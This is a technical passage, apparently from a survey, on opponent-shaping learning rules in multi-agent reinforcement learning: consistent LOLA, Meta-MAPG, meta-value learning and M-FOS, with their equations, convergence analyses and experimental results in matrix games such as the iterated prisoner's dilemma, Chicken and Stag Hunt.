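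The consistency equations can have more than one solution. For the tandem game with η = 1, Willi and colleagues give two solutions for B, −½(s − 2) and −2(s + 1). Both riders have to use the same one. If they use different ones, every learning step multiplies the total force's distance from its resting point by −1.5, so the force never settles.

Other games can have consistent rules with opposite outcomes. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, V(p, q) = −2 − p + 2q, and LOLA of every order lowers the chance of cooperating by η at each step. That rule is consistent, but so is the following rule at η = ½, provided the predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1:

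f(p, q) = ½(eᵖ⁺ᵠ⁻¹ − 1).

Two copies at p = 0.6 that use this rule each raise their probability of cooperating by 0.11. If one player cooperates slightly more, the rule increases the other player's step by 0.61 times as much. Each unit of the other's cooperation is worth 2, so the learner gains 1.22 for every 1 it gives up. Each player predicts the other's step correctly because both use the same rule. Below p = ½, the copies move toward defection, and their predictions are still correct.

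Consistency alone therefore does not determine whether copies cooperate. In such a game, it allows self-fulfilling expectations, and two designers who each trained their own pair of networks could get incompatible rules. In practice, Willi and colleagues found that repeated COLA runs in matching pennies and the tandem game gave nearly identical rules, with average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1, where 1 means that the updates point in exactly the same direction. They leave open whether consistent rules exist in every game.

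### Convergence at high look-ahead rates

Consistency has a clearer advantage in the Hamiltonian game, where one player's loss is xy and the other's is −xy. This is a simplified form of matching pennies, with its only fixed point at x = y = 0. Willi and colleagues prove that the game has only one consistent pair of linear rules:

f = −η(y + 2ηx) / (1 + 2η²) and g = −η(−x + 2ηy) / (1 + 2η²).

When both players follow these rules, each step multiplies their squared distance from the fixed point by

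(1 + η²) / (1 + 2η²)².

This is below 1 for every positive η and falls as η rises, so the players always converge, and they converge faster at higher rates. For LOLA with both correction terms, the factor is 1 − 3η² + 4η⁴. At η = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 for LOLA and 0.56 for the consistent rules, so LOLA converges slightly faster. At η = 1, it is 2 for LOLA, which diverges, and 0.22 for the consistent rules. Willi and colleagues also prove that SOS diverges whenever the rate exceeds 1. Its safeguards only scale the shaping term, and in this game the look-ahead term alone is enough to cause divergence.

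### How consistent the trained networks were

Willi and colleagues measured the consistency loss on random pairs of policies in each game. The table compares COLA with higher-order LOLA, using order six in the tandem game and order four in the other games.

| Game | Look-ahead rate | Higher-order LOLA | COLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tandem | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tandem | 1 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
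| Matching pennies | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum | 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ultimatum | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |
| Chicken | 1 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 381 | 1.06 |

In every game, higher orders make LOLA more consistent if the rate is below a certain threshold and less consistent if it is above. In the tandem game, the measured losses fell with order at a rate of 0.3 but not at 0.5, which fits the calculated threshold of ⅜. The figure of 131,072 also matches the formula for the diverging steps, which puts each rider's step at order six 256 away from the correct response to such a step, giving 2 × 256² = 131,072.

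COLA's advantage is at high rates. Below the threshold, its updates point in nearly the same direction as those of higher-order LOLA, but outside the polynomial games its networks satisfy the equations less exactly. The difference is largest in the iterated dilemma, where a policy has five parameters instead of one. At a rate of 0.03, even ordinary LOLA has a consistency loss of only 0.002, compared with 0.16 for COLA.

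### What the learners did

In the tandem game, COLA settled close to where eighth-order LOLA did, off the line of fixed points, as the theory predicts. At a rate of 0.8, COLA still converged, while LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA did not. In matching pennies at a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, but COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates. Willi and colleagues compared COLA networks trained for 800 steps and for 80,000 steps in this game. More consistent rules tended to produce less variation in the players' losses.

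The Ultimatum game gives the two players different roles. The first player has 10 dollars and proposes either an even split or one that keeps 8 and gives away 2. The second always accepts an even split but may reject the uneven one, which leaves both with nothing. If the first player proposes the even split with probability u and the second accepts the uneven one with probability v, their returns are

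5u + 8(1 − u)v and 5u + 2(1 − u)v.

Once the first player makes an uneven offer, the second always gains by accepting it, so naive learners tend toward the uneven split. When both players shape, each can threaten the other. The second player can reject uneven offers, which makes even ones more attractive to the first. The first player can rarely make even offers, which gives the second more reason to accept uneven ones. At u = v = ½, with the probabilities as parameters, the LOLA gradients are 1 − 16η for the first player and 1 − 34η for the second. Both are negative at η = 0.1, so the first player makes fewer even offers, the second rejects more uneven ones, and the players risk ending up with nothing.

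In the experiments, every method reached the uneven split at low rates. At high rates, COLA reliably reached the even split, while LOLA, SOS, fourth-order LOLA and competitive gradient descent did not. This result is the best experimental evidence that consistency can change an outcome, because COLA's consistency loss was also low in this game.

In Chicken, by contrast, consistency does not explain which methods avoid crashing. COLA, exact LOLA, competitive gradient descent and fourth-order LOLA all swerved at high rates, even though fourth-order LOLA had a consistency loss in the tens of thousands at a rate of 1.

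In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, at a rate of 0.03, all the methods defected because the shaping term is too small to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total return. Higher-order LOLA diverged at that rate, while ordinary LOLA and SOS learned a clearer tit-for-tat than COLA, even though both predict a naive opponent. COLA's loss of 1.06 shows that its networks were still some way from satisfying the equations, so the noise in its policies may come from imperfect training rather than from consistency itself.

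### What the equations leave out

A consistent learner's gradient is

V₁(x, y′) + V₂(x, y′) · ∂g(y, x)/∂x, where y′ = y + g(y, x).

A learner that models its copy correctly differs from exact LOLA only in predicting the opponent's next step more accurately. Its gradient still counts the learner's own return in the next episode, through the effect of that step. The learner also still evaluates this return at its old parameters x, so it keeps LOLA's other error of assuming that its own parameters will stay fixed while its opponent's change.

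Cooijmans and colleagues write down an objective that corrects this too. Each player follows the gradient of a function W that satisfies

W(x, y) = V(x + ηW₁(x, y), y + ηW₁(y, x)),

where W₁ is the derivative of W in its first argument. Both players now move, and both predicted moves match the real ones. In the tandem game at η = 0.1, the stable linear solution rests at a total of about 1.15, with a loss of 0.18 for each equal copy. That is barely better than the 0.20 that COLA's equations give, so the assumption of standing still accounts for little of the overshoot.

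COLA also keeps the timing error that Letcher and colleagues found in LOLA's objective, and its horizon is still a single learning step. In the tandem game, a rider that pedals harder counts the benefit it expects when the other gives way in the next episode. If both riders then stay at the higher total, the gradient omits the losses they incur in every later episode. Cooijmans and colleagues address this by replacing the next return with a discounted sum over all later ones.

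## Counting one's own later updates too: Meta-MAPG and meta-value learning

Consistent LOLA still accounts for only one learning step and treats the learner's own parameters as fixed. Meta-MAPG and meta-value learning also account for the learner's own later updates. Meta-MAPG covers several updates and assumes that every player learns naively. Meta-value learning drops that assumption and covers all future updates, with less weight on later episodes.

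### Differentiating through a chain of naive updates

Meta-MAPG stands for meta-multiagent policy gradient. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to find a starting policy from which a player will do well as everyone goes on learning. Suppose the players start at x₀ and y₀ and both make naive updates:

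xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + ηV₁(xₙ, yₙ) and yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + ηV₁(yₙ, xₙ).

The objective is the sum of the learner's returns after each of the first L updates, averaged over a population of opponents. It leaves out the return of the starting policies themselves. With exact gradients, the effect of x₀ on one of these returns is

V₁(xₙ, yₙ) · dxₙ/dx₀ + V₂(xₙ, yₙ) · dyₙ/dx₀.

Meta-MAPG's own-learning term accounts for how the starting policy changes the learner's own later parameters, and its peer-learning term accounts for how that policy changes the opponent's. LOLA's shaping term is a one-step version of the peer-learning term. The earlier method Meta-PG has only the own-learning term, because it assumes the learner cannot affect the opponent's learning.

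From the second update on, the two channels mix. The learner's own sensitivity to its starting point follows

dxₙ₊₁/dx₀ = [1 + ηV₁₁(xₙ, yₙ)] · dxₙ/dx₀ + ηV₁₂(xₙ, yₙ) · dyₙ/dx₀,

so part of what the own-learning term counts has passed through the opponent's parameters on the way.

When the updates come from sampled play, there is also a current-policy term, because the starting policy affects which episodes the players play and therefore what both learn from them. With exact gradients, no update depends on a particular sample, so this term averages to zero.

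All three terms weight the same rewards, the learner's own returns over L learning steps. Meta-MAPG therefore lengthens the effective episode but gives the opponent's rewards no weight.

### One update, with separate and tied parameters

For equal copies with one parameter each, let d = V₁₁(θ, θ) be the curvature of a player's return in its own parameter, and let a, b and c keep their earlier meanings. A prime marks a slope measured after the naive step, at θ′ = θ + ηa. If the copies have separate parameters, changing x₀ by one unit changes the learner's next parameter by 1 + ηd and the copy's by ηc. The one-step gradient is therefore

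a′(1 + ηd) + ηcb′.

If the parameters are tied, θ′ is the next parameter of both seats. The slope a depends on θ through both arguments of V₁, so it changes at the rate d + c, and the gradient becomes

(a′ + b′)(1 + η(d + c)).

Multiplying this out gives four products, one for each path from a seat's present behaviour to a seat's next parameters.

| Seat whose present behaviour changes | Through the learner's next parameters | Through the other seat's next parameters |
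| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner's own seat | a′(1 + ηd) | ηcb′ |
| Other seat | ηca′ | b′(1 + ηd) |

Copies with separate parameters count only the first row, while a learner with tied parameters counts all four products. When parameters are tied, the learner's update is also its peer's, so own learning and peer learning are the same.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, c and d are zero, so the two formulas reduce to a = −1 and a + b = +1. Meta-MAPG copies with separate parameters defect in this game no matter how many updates they unroll, because nothing one copy does changes what the other learns.

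In a Stag Hunt where both copies choose stag with probability 0.6 and η = 0.1, the naive step lowers both probabilities to 0.54. Meta-MAPG's own-learning term is then −0.84 and its peer-learning term is +0.864, for a total of +0.024, compared with +0.12 for LOLA. The total is smaller because Meta-MAPG accounts for the learner's own drop to 0.54, and a learner that hunts stag less often gains less from its partner hunting stag. If the copies' parameters are tied, the gradient is +1.85.

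### Looking further ahead with the wrong forecast

In the Stag Hunt, a longer unroll mostly hurts if the copies recalculate the Meta-MAPG gradient before every update and follow it. The table gives the probability of choosing stag above which equal copies with separate parameters move toward joint stag, at η = 0.1.

| Rule | Copies move to stag from |
| --- | --- |
| LOLA | p > 0.583 |
| Meta-MAPG, L = 1 | p > 0.597 |
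| Meta-MAPG, L = 2 | p > 0.595 |
| Meta-MAPG, L = 3 | p > 0.611 |
| Meta-MAPG, L = 7 | p > 0.697 |
| Naive | p > 0.75 |

Naive copies that start below 0.75 drift toward hare faster and faster. From 0.65, the forecast for the next five updates is 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.37 and 0.21. In the later episodes of that forecast, a player who chooses stag is usually alone, so extra stag-hunting enters the gradient as a loss. The copies would not follow this path if they acted on a better forecast, but this is the only forecast available to Meta-MAPG.

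The unrolled gradient also grows quickly. A shared change in the two starting policies grows by a factor of 1.4 per update here, or about 10.5 over seven updates. Lee and colleagues describe the general problem that learning amplifies small disturbances, so gradients through long unrolls can explode, especially when the unroll also passes through the opponent's learning.

### Experiments with a learned starting policy

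Kim and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG against naive learners, not against copies. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they generated 480 starting opponents, some inclined to cooperate and some to defect, and reserved 40 for the final test. Meta-MAPG trained a starting policy for a recurrent network. In the test, the network and a new opponent each made seven ordinary policy-gradient updates.

Meta-MAPG's total reward over those updates was 13.77, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. The learners without a peer term began by defecting, and their opponents soon did the same. Meta-MAPG began by cooperating, then took advantage of its opponent's attempts to cooperate. When the test opponents differed markedly from those in training, Meta-MAPG scored 11.12 and Meta-PG scored 7.60.

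In rock-paper-scissors, Meta-MAPG learned to lose slightly in the first two episodes and win more in the later ones. Removing either the own-learning or the peer-learning term reduced its performance. However, the peer-learning term added little in a cooperative task where two agents each controlled three joints of the same simulated robot. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shared reward, because the teammate was already learning to do what benefited the learner.

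Lu and colleagues later ran the self-play test. They report that Meta-MAPG could handle only seven updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they wrote a version called M-MAML that uses exact returns and unrolls 100 updates. It learned starting policies close to tit-for-tat. Two M-MAML players scored −1.17 each, slightly worse than the −1.09 of two LOLA learners. Cooijmans and colleagues, using their own implementation, got −1.22 for M-MAML and −1.04 for LOLA.

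Lu and colleagues object that Meta-MAPG, like LOLA, wrongly assumes a naive opponent in self-play. In M-MAML, however, both copies do make naive updates after choosing their starting policies, so the forecast uses the right learning rule. The forecast is still wrong about the copy's starting policy, because the training opponents had random policies and the copy has a carefully chosen one. If the players instead follow the Meta-MAPG gradient at every update, the forecast also uses the wrong learning rule.

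There is little evidence from larger games. Lu and colleagues left Meta-MAPG out of their Coin Game comparison because earlier work had found that the method achieved little even in a simplified, fully cooperative version of the game. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) left it out for the same reason.

### Which equilibrium the copies reach

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, use Meta-MAPG for a different purpose. Naive learners converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it, but many games have several, and some are much better than others. The paper asks whether Meta-MAPG can enlarge the basin of a good equilibrium, meaning the set of starting points from which learners reach it. Each player has its own parameters and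 follows

naive gradient + λ × (own-learning term + peer-learning term),

where λ sets the strength of the correction.

At a Nash equilibrium where every player's gradient is zero, the players don't move, so a′ = a = 0 and the own-learning term vanishes. The peer-learning term, ηcb′, can still be nonzero. In the Stag Hunt above, p = 0.75 is such an equilibrium and also marks the edge of the naive basin for equal copies. The peer-learning term there is 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2, which pushes both copies toward stag.

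Shcherbinin and colleagues tested this on a Stag Hunt, using a 21 × 21 grid of starting policy pairs. The basin of joint stag, meaning the starting points from which both players learn to hunt stag, grew from 27.0 per cent of the grid under naive learning to 42.6 per cent under Meta-MAPG. Meta-MAPG added 72 starting points to the basin, all along its old boundary, and removed none. They then separated the effects of the two terms in 100 runs per method, using the same random seeds for each method.

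| Terms added to the naive gradient | Stag Hunt, runs reaching cooperation | Iterated prisoner's dilemma, runs reaching cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 8% |
| Own learning only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for all of the improvement in the Stag Hunt and most of it in the dilemma. The 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without the term overlap slightly in the Stag Hunt but not in the dilemma. The gap between 32 and 37 per cent could easily be noise, so these runs give no firm evidence that counting one's own updates helps.

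The result is not due to larger updates. Naive learners' basin stayed at 27.2 per cent when they took steps as large on average as Meta-MAPG's early ones. Increasing λ from 0 to 5 raised the basin from 29.8 to 62.8 per cent.

The enlargement theorem holds only if the correction points toward the desired equilibrium near that equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues did not measure this condition directly, but they compared the first peer correction at each grid point with the direction of joint cooperation and found an average cosine similarity of 0.83. Nothing guarantees such close agreement in other games, and in Chicken and the tandem game, LOLA's correction pushes equal copies in the wrong direction.

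### Fading the correction out

The peer-learning term can remain active at an equilibrium, so leaving it on may change where the players settle. In the tandem game with one unrolled update, η = 0.1 and λ = 1, equal copies settle at a total force of 1.15 instead of 1, with a loss of 0.17 each.

Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose to "shape then cool". The learners use the correction for a warm-up period, then switch it off or reduce λ quickly enough that the later corrections, each multiplied by its step size, have a finite sum. If the players are already in the right basin and stay there, they converge to the original equilibrium. The learners can end the warm-up on a fixed schedule or in response to an observable signal, such as the rate of cooperation.

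In 80 Stag Hunt runs of 2,000 steps, 31.25 per cent of naive pairs reached cooperation. The rate was 41.25 per cent with a constant correction and 42.5 per cent with the schedule, a difference that is not statistically significant. Stag Hunt is a poor test of whether cooling is necessary because its good equilibrium is a corner, where both players always choose stag. A small correction cannot move players away from a corner that the naive gradient already pushes them into.

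The results did not clearly hold for neural networks. In a cooking game that requires two agents to coordinate, learners with only the peer-learning term had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the baseline, but a single run that scored 117 accounted for almost all of that average. The median was zero for every method. None of the 25 runs with a fixed handover learned the task. In a prisoner's dilemma with networks, every method tested ended in mutual defection.

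### A value for the whole course of learning

Meta-value learning, or MeVa, replaces the naive forecast with a forecast of the method's own behaviour. Cooijmans and colleagues treat learning as a game in its own right, in which the current pair of policies is the state and each learning step is a move. They define the meta-value V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), where f is the ordinary return, x is the pair of policies and x′ is the pair after every player has followed the gradient of its own meta-value. Here V already stands for the ordinary return, so write W for the meta-value:

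W(x, y) = V(x, y) + γW(x′, y′),

with x′ = x + ηW₁(x, y) and y′ = y + ηW₁(y, x).

Replacing W on the right with its own definition again and again gives

V(x₀, y₀) + γV(x₁, y₁) + γ²V(x₂, y₂) + …

Each player follows the gradient of this sum with respect to its own parameters. The predicted updates are the ones that MeVa copies make, so the forecast is correct for both players at every later step. The gradient includes the effects of both players' later updates, but only on the player's own returns.

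This γ discounts learning steps rather than rounds within an episode. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the horizon is roughly 10 updates at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.95, with no sharp cut-off.

### Training the meta-value

The definition of W refers to its own gradient, so it gives no direct way to calculate an update. Cooijmans and colleagues train a neural network that takes both players' parameters as input and estimates W. The procedure has two nested loops.

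1. Start from a random pair of policies and let the players follow the gradient of the network's estimate for a number of updates.
2. At each pair of policies along the way, compare the network's estimate with the actual return plus γ times its estimate for the next pair.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference, then start again with new policies.

The training passes information about distant episodes back one update at a time, through the estimates. It never differentiates through a chain of updates, so it avoids the exploding gradients of a long unroll.

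Because an untrained network gives meaningless gradients, the network in the matrix games estimates only the value from the next pair of policies onward, and the learner adds the exact naive gradient of the current return. Training also draws γ at random between 0 and 1, with values near the extremes most likely. The learner explores by flipping the signs of some of the network's final hidden units for a whole trajectory. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, players trained only at γ = 0.95 ended in mutual defection.

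Two MeVa copies have separate policy parameters but share one value network, so their predictions of what each will do next match. The self-play results don't show whether copies with independently trained value networks would be compatible. The same question arises for consistent LOLA.

### Two games in which a longer horizon has opposite effects

The first test was the Logistic Game, in which each player has a single parameter. If p and q are the logistic functions of the two parameters, the first player's return is 8pq − 4p, minus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing without limit. The game is in effect a Stag Hunt in which the risky choice returns 4 if the other player makes it too and −4 if not, while the safe choice returns 0. It has two stable fixed points, and both players prefer the one where both take the risk.

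Naive learners go to whichever point is nearer. LOLA enlarges the preferred basin slightly, and consistent LOLA enlarges it more but overshoots the point at high learning rates. With MeVa, the basin grows as γ increases, and above γ = 0.9 MeVa reaches the preferred point from everywhere in the region that Cooijmans and colleagues surveyed.

From a bad starting point, a naive forecast ends at the safe outcome, and a small change in policy doesn't change that. MeVa's forecast ends at the better outcome, so moving toward that outcome makes the higher returns arrive sooner. The forecast is correct because both copies act on it.

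In the tandem game, the same long horizon does harm. At any resting point, suppose one rider adds a unit of force. Both riders then ease off equally until the total is back where it was, which leaves the first rider pedalling half a unit harder than before and the other half a unit less hard. The cost of the higher total is temporary, but the advantage over the other rider lasts. If a fraction μ of the disturbance in the total s remains after each update, the extra force changes the rider's return n updates later by

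(1 − 2s)μⁿ + 1.

At rest, the discounted sum of these changes is zero, so

2s − 1 = (1 − γμ)/(1 − γ).

The fraction μ depends on γ and η. The table gives the stable solution at η = 0.1, with W multiplied by 1 − γ to keep the updates on a comparable scale, as Cooijmans and colleagues do in the matrix games.

| γ | x + y at rest | Loss of each equal copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
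| 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 3.13 | 6.64 |

Both riders predict each other's updates perfectly and count all of the later losses, yet they do worse the further they look ahead. Each pushes for a lasting advantage, but neither gets one because the other pushes equally hard. If their parameters were tied, neither could gain an advantage over the other, and they would settle at a total of ½ with a loss of −0.25 for any γ. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that MeVa, like LOLA, does not preserve the Nash equilibria of the original game.

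### The tournament

Cooijmans and colleagues then compared the methods on three repeated matrix games, with γ = 0.95 for MeVa. Most results are averages over 1,024 pairs of policies, each trained for 300 updates. The table gives each player's return when both use the same method.

| Method in both seats | Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Matching pennies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | −1.99 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
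| LOLA | −1.04 | −1.64 | 0.03 |
| M-MAML | −1.22 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| MeVa | −1.05 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, MeVa copies cooperate about as well as LOLA copies. MeVa improves more clearly on LOLA in Chicken, where the two players' payoffs sum to zero unless they crash. The MeVa copies' return of −0.08 means that they crash in about 0.08 per cent of rounds, compared with 1.6 per cent for LOLA copies. LOLA's return here is far better than the −85.96 that Lu and colleagues found with the same payoffs. Matching pennies is a poor test of self-play, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

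MeVa's long horizon mattered more against other methods. In the dilemma it scored −0.55 against a naive learner, which got −2.00, partly through extortion, a policy that makes cooperating the opponent's best response even though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. It scored −0.53 against M-MAML, which got −1.99, but lost narrowly to LOLA, −1.15 to −1.03. In Chicken it scored 0.96 against the naive learner and again lost to LOLA, −0.23 to 0.14. The same method cooperates with its copy and exploits a simpler learner, although the experimenters trained a separate value network for each kind of opponent.

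### Beyond a discounted horizon

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any discounted sum is still short-sighted, because it gives little weight to rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away. Their method, FURTHER, maximises the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the behaviour the players eventually settle into, however long that takes.

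One self-play test used a game with identical payoffs for both players and two equilibria, one better than the other. Over 20 runs, pairs of FURTHER learners consistently reached the better equilibrium, while pairs that used a discounted return could settle on the worse one. Raising the discount factor toward 1 was not an adequate substitute for FURTHER, because it made the discounted learner unstable in a related game.

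To keep the problem tractable, FURTHER looks for the best fixed policy while the other players learn. Unlike Meta-MAPG and MeVa, it therefore treats the learner's own parameters as constant in its objective. That assumption is false for two FURTHER copies that are still learning, as it is for LOLA copies.

MeVa correctly accounts for both players' later updates, but its value network has to read their complete policies. This is easy for policies of five numbers but very hard for large neural networks. Lee and colleagues add that each new game requires a new value network. The discount factor is also hard to choose, because its effect depends on the learning rate and on how the policies are parameterised.

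## Model-free shaping against copies: M-FOS

The shaping methods described so far all need derivatives of an opponent's learning step, a chain of steps or a learned value. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced a year before meta-value learning, works by trial and error. The learner tries different ways of changing its policy from one episode to the next, records the rewards that follow, and repeats those that led to higher rewards. "Model-free" means it needs no model of how the opponent learns.

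### The meta-game

M-FOS plays a meta-game in which each move is a policy for one episode of the underlying game. The state is the pair of policies the two players used in the previous episode, and the reward is the learner's return in the episode played with its new policy. Meanwhile, the opponent updates its own policy by whatever rule it uses, and these updates are part of the learner's environment. A meta-episode starts from random policies and lasts 100 episodes in the matrix games and 16 in the Coin Game.

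Training produces a meta-policy, a rule for choosing the next policy in each state. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it is a small neural network that takes ten numbers as input, five for each player's policy, and outputs a probability distribution from which the learner's next five are drawn. M-FOS therefore has access to the opponent's policy here, but not to the opponent's payoffs or learning rule. In the Coin Game, the policies are too large to use as input. Instead, a recurrent meta-policy processes the games just played and outputs a short list of numbers that a second network uses to choose moves.

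Learning now happens at two levels. Each new policy within a meta-episode is a learning step, as before. Between meta-episodes, the training program also adjusts the meta-policy (an "outer update").

### Comparing totals instead of differentiating

The simplified iterated dilemma shows how this replaces LOLA's derivatives. The opponent is a naive learner with a step size of 0.25, and it cooperates with probability q = ½. Its gradient is −1 + 2γr, where r measures how strongly the learner shaping it reciprocates. Suppose that the shaping learner cooperates half the time overall in the first episode, whatever r is, and then defects throughout a second.

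| Learner's r in episode 1 | Learner's return, episode 1 | Opponent's next q | Learner's return, episode 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.35 | −1.31 | −2.81 |
| 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.63 | −0.73 | −2.23 |

The first episode gives no reason to prefer either policy, but reciprocity earns the higher total reward. M-FOS needs only the totals. It makes each chosen policy more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed, as REINFORCE does with single actions, without calculating how the opponent's gradient depends on r.

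On average, such comparisons recover the derivative that LOLA approximates. If the opponent moves to y₁ = y₀ + ηV₁(y₀, x₀) and the learner then plays x₁, the effect of x₀ on the sum of the two returns, with x₁ held fixed, is

V₁(x₀, y₀) + V₂(x₁, y₁) · ηV₁₂(y₀, x₀).

The second term is LOLA's shaping term with two of its errors corrected. The opponent responds at the right time, to the policy it has just played against, and the learner evaluates the next return at the policy it will actually use.

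Trial and error also avoids the endless chain of mutual prediction in higher-order LOLA. An M-FOS learner plays against its copy and observes the returns, so it doesn't need an explicit model of how the copy responds, even if that response is very complicated.

### A schedule for self-play

Against a naive learner, the meta-game is an ordinary single-player problem. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that this holds only while the other player's learning rule stays constant. In "meta-self-play", where two M-FOS learners train against each other, every outer update changes both meta-policies. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that training then "reduces to independent learning", which is unstable in such games and depends heavily on its starting point.

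They solve this by introducing the copy gradually. In each meta-episode, a learner faces a naive learner with probability λ and its copy otherwise. λ starts at 1 and falls to 0, slowly enough that each meta-policy stays close to the best response to its current mix of opponents. The paper describes this schedule only in words, but Lee and colleagues give the numbers from the published code. λ reaches 0 after 667 of 1,024 outer updates in the iterated dilemma, and after 200 of 1,000 in the Coin Game. The two learners start from different parameters and each trains on its own rewards, so they are copies only in the minimal sense.

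The idea comes from the tracing procedure in game theory, where players start from a shared guess about how the others will behave and then adjust to one another until they settle. In M-FOS, the shared guess is that the other player is a naive learner. LOLA starts with the same assumption but keeps it throughout.

### Scores

The table gives the average return Lu and colleagues report for each player when both use the same method. The naive learner in the Coin Game uses PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

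| Game | M-FOS pair | LOLA pair | Naive pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | −1.01 | −1.09 | −1.98 |
| Chicken | −0.01 | −85.96 | 0.00 |
| Coin Game | 20.56 | not tested | 4.25 |

Judging by their payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS copies cooperate in 99 per cent of rounds and LOLA copies in 91 per cent. The M-FOS copies mostly end up with policies close to tit-for-tat. Their lead over LOLA is small, since LOLA pairs scored −1.06 with exact gradients in the original experiments by Foerster and colleagues and −1.04 in those by Cooijmans and colleagues. In Chicken, M-FOS copies crash in about one round in 10,000, but naive learners do just as well.

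The Coin Game score is a total over all 16 episodes, or about 1.3 points per episode for each player. It is the least certain of the three scores, because when Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code, only one of their three runs reached the pass mark.

M-FOS's results against other methods depend on how the experimenters trained the meta-policy. They used both PPO and a genetic algorithm, which randomly varies many networks and keeps the best. Their main results use the better of the two for each opponent. The returns in the iterated dilemma are listed below, with M-FOS first in each pair.

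| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M-FOS copy | −1.01, −1.01 | not reported |
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

The finding that M-FOS can exploit LOLA therefore comes entirely from runs that used the genetic algorithm. When M-FOS is trained with PPO, as it was for the self-play scores, it and LOLA cooperate.

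In Chicken, M-FOS lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87, because it started from a random policy and LOLA committed to going straight after one update. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, it won, 0.5 to −1.5.

### Why the same method extorts learners and cooperates with copies

Judging by their returns when they play each other, the naive learner cooperates in about 95 per cent of rounds and M-FOS in about 40 per cent. A player that always defected would get at least −2, so the naive learner's −2.14 results from its own slow learning. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until its opponent has become cooperative, then alternates between plain defection and a policy that rewards cooperation just enough. Because the naive learner changes only a little at each step, it is still cooperating when M-FOS defects, and M-FOS starts rewarding it again before it has learned to stop.

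The policy that rewards cooperation just enough resembles zero-determinant extortion, which fixes the ratio between the two players' gains whatever the opponent does. An extortioner in the simplified dilemma might cooperate with probability 0.7 after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, the long-run returns are

−2 + 1.3q for the extortioner and −2 + 0.4q for the opponent.

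The opponent does best by always cooperating, although the extortioner gains more than three times as much from it. The extortioner could gain even more by lowering 0.7 to just above 0.52, the threshold at which cooperating still benefits the opponent.

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against an opponent that receives M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps toward the best response to it. M-FOS still scored −0.71, about what the extortioner in this example gets from a fully cooperative opponent.

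Two such extortioners would do badly together. Each would cooperate with 0.7 times the probability that the other cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation would die out. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that M-FOS trained only on naive learners ranked near the bottom when it played its own copy, in both the dilemma and Chicken.

Further training against the copy changes this. An extortioner reciprocates with r = 0.7, so its opponent's gradient is −1 + 2 × 0.96 × 0.7, or about +0.34. Each copy therefore gains by cooperating more, and ordinary independent learning is enough to move both toward full cooperation. As defections become rare, the pressure to forgive them fades, so the copies keep most of their retaliation. Two untrained shapers with r near zero would each face a gradient of about −1 and learn to defect. The schedule works because both copies first learn to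 reciprocate by training against naive learners.

Meulemans and colleagues confirmed both halves of this account using exact gradients in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative once they trained against each other, while agents that trained only against each other from the start never escaped mutual defection. They give this as the reason Lu and colleagues' schedule succeeds.

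Lu and colleagues trained a separate meta-policy for each type of opponent. Their results therefore show that one training method can produce both behaviours, but not that a single M-FOS agent can recognise a copy and treat it differently from a naive learner.

### The edge of the effective episode moves up a level

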